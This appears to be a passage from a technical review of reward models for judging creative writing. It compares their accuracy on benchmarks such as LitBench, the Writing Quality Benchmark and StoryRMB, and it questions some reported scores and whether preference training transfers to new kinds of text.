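*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling* reports English results for some of the same reward models. Its Skywork figures are probably copied, like those for the prompted judges, but its RM-R1 figures differ from the originals, which suggests that the researchers reran those models.

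| Model | Original English score, % | Later English score, % |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8 | 59.8 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8 | 57.4 |

The DeepSeek version's score hardly changed, but the Qwen2.5 version's fell by 22 points, too much to be chance with 1,200 pairs. If the lower score is right, the seven reward models average 55.5% in English, the same as the 14 prompted judges.

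The order of the texts might explain both scores. Ying and colleagues describe a test in which each reward model assigns a score to each text. RM-R1 instead reads both texts together and names the better one, so their script must have put the texts in some order, which the paper doesn't describe. If the chosen text always came first, a model that favoured the first position would have scored too high.

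Let f be the share of pairs on which the model picks whichever text comes first, and c the share on which it picks the chosen text in either order. With the chosen text always first, the score would be f + c. With the order balanced, it would be f/2 + c. Then

f = 2 × (81.8 − 59.8) = 44%, and c = 81.8 − 44 = 37.8%.

The model would give contradictory answers on 44% of the pairs and correct answers on 67.5% of the rest. These figures are plausible because Qwen3-Max had almost the same ones (43% and 65%) in the 2026 retest of prompted judges. But the explanation is untested, and a difference in prompts or in the handling of replies could also be responsible. Running the model on every pair in both orders would easily settle the question.

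Until someone does, 59.8% is the more believable figure because it is close to the scores of related models. The 81.8% figure would mean that a small general-purpose reward model is far better at judging writing than any other model tested. It is weak evidence that reward models can solve the problem, and even weaker evidence that generative reward models already have.

### Training on Reddit votes

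The evidence for training is much stronger on LitBench. Fein and colleagues trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories from before 2023 and tested them on later stories. Their best sequence classifier, based on an 8B Llama model, and their best generative model each matched the votes on 78% of pairs. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%.

The gain is larger when the same model is compared before and after training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.1% when prompted, and training on the votes added about 20 points. Size made little difference for the generative model that answered with only a letter, and the researchers suggest that a version with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters would do about as well. That would make a trained judge much cheaper to run than Claude. The five-point lead is over prompted models from early 2025, though, and newer ones may have narrowed it.

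Careful selection of the training pairs mattered more than their number. In a side experiment, a 1B Llama model levelled off at 65% accuracy when trained on 395,000 pairs in which the winning story didn't have to be posted later than the losing one. With 1.03 million pairs in which the winner was always posted later, but which weren't balanced for length, it levelled off at 70%. Both versions did worse than a model trained on the much smaller, cleaner set.

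*UniCreative*'s reward model was also trained on LitBench pairs, along with 6,000 pairs of Chinese greetings. *UniCreative* reports that a version based on Qwen3-8B scored 80.7% on LitBench, up from 68.8% before training. Even the smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, rose from 47.7% to 72.8%, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, it is unclear what these scores measure. *UniCreative* describes them as agreement with other companies' model judges, but the scores it lists for comparison are LitBench's figures for agreement with Reddit votes. If the 80.7% measures agreement with model judges, it can't show that the reward model predicts votes better than the models it is compared with.

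### From Reddit stories to machine-written ones

Developers mostly want a reward model to judge stories written by another model. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, has models write new stories for LitBench prompts and uses a trained generative reward model to decide which model wins. The method depends on the reward model's judgments remaining reliable for machine-written stories.

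Fein and colleagues tested their best classifier against human readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the classifier picked the best and worst for each prompt. Forty-six online workers then compared the two stories, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the story the classifier had rated best 56.4% of the time.

The researchers say this confirms that their model generalises to new stories. The result does suggest a small effect in the right direction. With 400 to 520 votes, 56.4% would be nearly three standard errors above 50% if the votes were independent, but votes on the same pair aren't, so the real margin of error is wider. The result is also modest given that the test compared the best of 64 stories with the worst, which should be much easier than comparing two chosen at random.

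The fall from 78% to 56% may be partly due to disagreement among the workers. General readers in the study of literary excerpts barely agreed with one another about quality, and if these workers disagreed as much, no judge could have matched them much better. LitBench's votes come from a crowd, which averages out some of that disagreement. Without knowing how much the workers agreed with one another, we can't tell how much of the fall is due to the classifier.

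### Training on expert edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) on a different kind of preference, using 1,000 AI-written paragraphs from LAMP and professional writers' edited versions of them. The edited version counts as better, and each version also has a quality score from 1 to 10. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the most accurate WQRM, a small model trained on both the comparisons and the scores, reaches 74.3% on the Writing Quality Benchmark, ten points above the best prompted judge.

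The next table breaks down that result by part. It also shows Skywork-8B, a general reward model, and the LitBench classifier, which Fein and colleagues ran on the same benchmark.

| Part | WQRM, % | o3, prompted, % | Skywork-8B, % | LitBench classifier, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 99.8 | 67.7 | 90.3 | 50.2 |
| LAMP | 72.6 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 47.8 |
| Art or Artifice | 80.6 | 85.4 | 68.1 | 47.2 |
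| Style Mimic | 67.3 | 67.5 | 34.0 | 66.8 |
| LM Arena | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 53.8 |
| Average | 74.3 | 64.3 | 60.5 | 53.1 |

WQRM's lead over o3 comes entirely from Synthetic Mirror and LAMP. On Synthetic Mirror it may only be detecting AI prose, and the LAMP test pairs come from the same collection as its training data. On the other three parts, o3 averages 70.8% and WQRM 66.3%. WQRM scores 51.0% on LM Arena, where members of the public voted on chatbot replies. That is indistinguishable from guessing, so the paper's claim that WQRM generalises strongly to four new datasets is hard to maintain for this one.

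WQRM did better when professional writers judged new text. The researchers had GPT-4o and Llama write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and generated 20 edited versions of each. Nine writers then ranked the original draft, an edited version chosen at random, and the one WQRM scored highest. On average, the original ranked 2.26, the random version 2.09 and WQRM's top choice 1.58, where 1 is best. Overall, WQRM and the writers agreed on 66% of comparisons.

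WQRM also predicted writers' preferences better when its scores for two texts were further apart. A writer preferred the higher-scoring text about 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. A developer could therefore use only the comparisons with a large gap. This is good evidence that WQRM can guide the editing of AI prose, but the task is very close to the one WQRM was trained for, with similar readers and texts.

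### Training on stories

The table gives some of the results from *StoryAlign* on StoryRMB's four-way choices, where guessing scores 25%. The pairwise figures use the same rough conversion as before.

| Model | Kind of judge | Accuracy out of four, % | Pairwise equivalent, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoryReward-Qwen | Trained on stories | 75.0 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 66.3 | 86 |
| StoryReward-Llama | Trained on stories | 61.4 | 83 |
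| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 53.5 | 78 |
| ArmoRM | General reward model | 49.7 | 75 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | General reward model | 32.7 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 24.3 | 49 |
| WQRM | Trained on expert edits | 24.0 | 49 |
| QRM | General reward model | 14.9 | 34 |

The general reward models score between 14.9% and 49.7%, all well below GPT-4o. QRM scores nearly eight standard errors below guessing, so it must tend to prefer the stories labeled worse in the benchmark. WQRM, the top model on its own benchmark, does no better than guessing on this one.

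Training on stories raised Qwen3-8B from 53.5% to 75.0% and Llama 3.1 8B from 24.3% to 61.4%. StoryReward-Llama still scored below GPT-4o, so a trained judge isn't always better than a good prompted one.

StoryReward's training data closely resemble its test, StoryRMB. Of roughly 100,000 training pairs, about 30,000 pair a human-written story with an AI rewrite that deliberately damages something, such as the ending, and the human version is always labeled as better. In 45% of the StoryRMB items, the right answer is also a human story and the alternatives are AI stories. A language model chose the labels for more than half of the training pairs, and language models supplied the initial ranking for another third of the test items. StoryReward could gain a lot on the test just by learning how the developers decide which story is better.

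A separate experiment provides more independent evidence. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and people ranked them. Each reward model then selected the story it scored highest from every set. When StoryReward was compared with another reward model, people ranked its choice below the other model's less than 30% of the time. All the stories came from one AI model, so recognising human writing couldn't have helped. The experiment compared StoryReward only with other reward models, so it doesn't show whether StoryReward would have beaten GPT-4o.

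### Does the training transfer?

These results suggest that preference training helps on tests that resemble the training data but transfers poorly to others. The clearest example is the LitBench classifier, whose accuracy fell from 78% on Reddit stories to an average of 53.1% on the Writing Quality Benchmark, even though both tests are meant to measure writing quality.

The classifier's one good result there supports the same explanation. It matched WQRM and o3 with 66.8% on Style Mimic, the only part in which people wrote both texts, as they did in LitBench. On LAMP, which pairs AI-written drafts with expert edits, it did little better than guessing. Readers' tastes probably matter too, but the members of the public who voted on chatbot replies may have had more in common with Reddit users, and the classifier still judged those replies less well than it judged comparisons between an award-winning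 author and a student.

A trained classifier that transfers poorly can still do better than a prompted model. On both Synthetic Mirror and LAMP, GPT-4o usually preferred the text that counted as worse. The LitBench classifier scored near 50% on both, so its training may have left it without GPT-4o's strong preference for AI prose. A judge that chooses almost at random could do less damage when used to train a writing model than one that consistently rewards the worse text.

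*EnGRICH* provides a further check with models from 2026. It presents a method for training generative reward models on 60,000 pairs, 6,000 from LitBench and the rest covering general chat, code, mathematics, safety and instruction following. The researchers tested the resulting models on LitBench and on the LM Arena votes from the Writing Quality Benchmark.

| Model | LitBench, % | LM Arena, % |
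|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, before training | 67.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, EnGRICH training | 69.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 62.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, EnGRICH training | 65.7 | 61.2 |
| RM-R1-14B | 65.1 | 58.9 |
| UniRRM-14B | 63.1 | 56.8 |
| UltraRM-13B | 69.8 | 59.1 |

The training mixture added about 3 points on LitBench, compared with about 20 from training only on LitBench pairs. It added almost 6 points on LM Arena, even though it included LitBench stories and no LM Arena votes. LM Arena consists of chatbot replies, as do most of the training pairs. Judging by these two tests, training on similar texts helps even when the labels come from a different group of people.

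RM-R1-14B scored slightly below the untrained Gemma model on both tests, although it was well ahead on general reward-model benchmarks. Of the six public reward models in the paper, UltraRM-13B had the lowest average on the five general tests (63.5%, compared with 75.6% for UniRRM-14B, the highest) but came first on LitBench. The models differ in training data and starting model, so this doesn't show that general ability makes a judge worse, but it does make general leaderboards a poor guide for developers choosing a reward model for fiction.

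RM-Mistral-7B is an exception to the pattern, since it did quite well on WritingPreferenceBench's English pairs with only general preference training. The chosen texts in the benchmark tend to be longer, which could have helped it. Researchers could test that by checking whether its accuracy is higher on pairs in which the chosen text is longer.

### Does it help a trained judge to reason first?

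Ying and colleagues conclude that judging writing well may require a model to reason in words before giving a verdict. Their evidence is mainly RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's score of 81.8%. But the 7B DeepSeek RM-R1 model also reasons first, and it scored lower than RM-Mistral-7B in both languages, with 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese. The RM-R1 models also differ from the classifiers in their starting models and training data, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of reasoning even if the 81.8% were correct.

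LitBench offers a cleaner comparison because Fein and colleagues trained both of their generative models on the same pairs. Writing an explanation before the verdict lowered accuracy from about 78% to 72%. They suggest that written reasoning adds noise when a model judges a story.

The source of the explanations may matter too. The explaining model imitated examples written by GPT-4.1, which itself matched the Reddit votes only 70% of the time. A model trained on GPT-4.1's explanations may also pick up some of its preferences, which would pull its accuracy towards GPT-4.1's. In that case, the problem would be poor reasoning in the training examples rather than reasoning in general. We can't tell which is true from this experiment because it used only one teacher model.

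*UniCreative* reports 80.7% on LitBench even though its reward model writes criteria before its verdict. This may not be a direct contradiction, because the model started from a newer version of Qwen and *UniCreative* doesn't report a version trained without criteria. The model also bases its criteria only on the writing request. For a scary story, they might emphasise atmosphere and a plot twist. Writing such criteria may be less risky than arguing about two particular stories, since a persuasive argument for the wrong story could lead the model to a wrong verdict.

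The WQRM experiments suggest that explanations can help during training even if the judge doesn't write any later. Chakrabarty and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet explain the training pairs, guided by five examples from professional writers. A 70B Llama model trained only on the comparisons scored 57.6% on their benchmark. It reached 67.3% when it learned to write an explanation with its verdict, and 70.2% when the explanations appeared only in its training input. Nearly all of the improvement came from Synthetic Mirror and Art or Artifice, which both include comparisons of human and AI writing, so the explanations may have mostly taught the model to recognise AI prose. On LM Arena and LAMP, gains were 1 to 5 points.

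*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle varied preferences, found that generative models were at a disadvantage on writing. Skywork-V2-Qwen3, a sequence classifier, scored 67.7% on writing, while a generative model scored 62.4%. On reasoning tasks they scored almost the same, 65.9% and 65.7%. The paper suggests that long texts distracted the generative models because they varied more in wording and layout. The two models differ in other ways, but the result is the opposite of what the WritingPreferenceBench comparison would predict.

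A weakness in the usual training method, reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer, could explain why reasoning helps in some experiments and not in others. When a judge has only two possible answers, it will often reach the right one for a bad reason, and the training then rewards the bad reasoning too. In *EnGRICH*, training Gemma 3 12B this way barely changed its LitBench score, which went from 67.0% to 66.7%.

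EnGRICH also rewards the quality of the explanation. A second model, which first learned from 12,000 pairs with human critiques, lists the points that a good explanation should cover. It then counts how many the judge gets right (m), leaves out (u) or gets wrong (e), and computes

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

The reward is 1 + λq for a correct verdict and zero for a wrong one, where λ sets how much the explanation counts. If the judge gets two of four points right, omits one and gets one wrong, q is 4/7, or about 0.57. If it reaches the same verdict but covers none of the points, q is zero.

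When the researchers removed only this reward, Gemma's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 67.2% on LitBench and from 65.2% to 62.1% on LM Arena. On a separate set of general chat pairs, the share of correct verdicts with unreliable explanations rose from 17% to 26%, according to a GPT-5.5 judge that compared the explanations with human critiques. Better-supervised reasoning therefore seems to make a trained judge more accurate, though by only 2 or 3 points on writing. Even with this reward, the Gemma model was about eight points behind the LitBench classifier, which writes no reasoning but was trained on more than seven times as many Reddit pairs.
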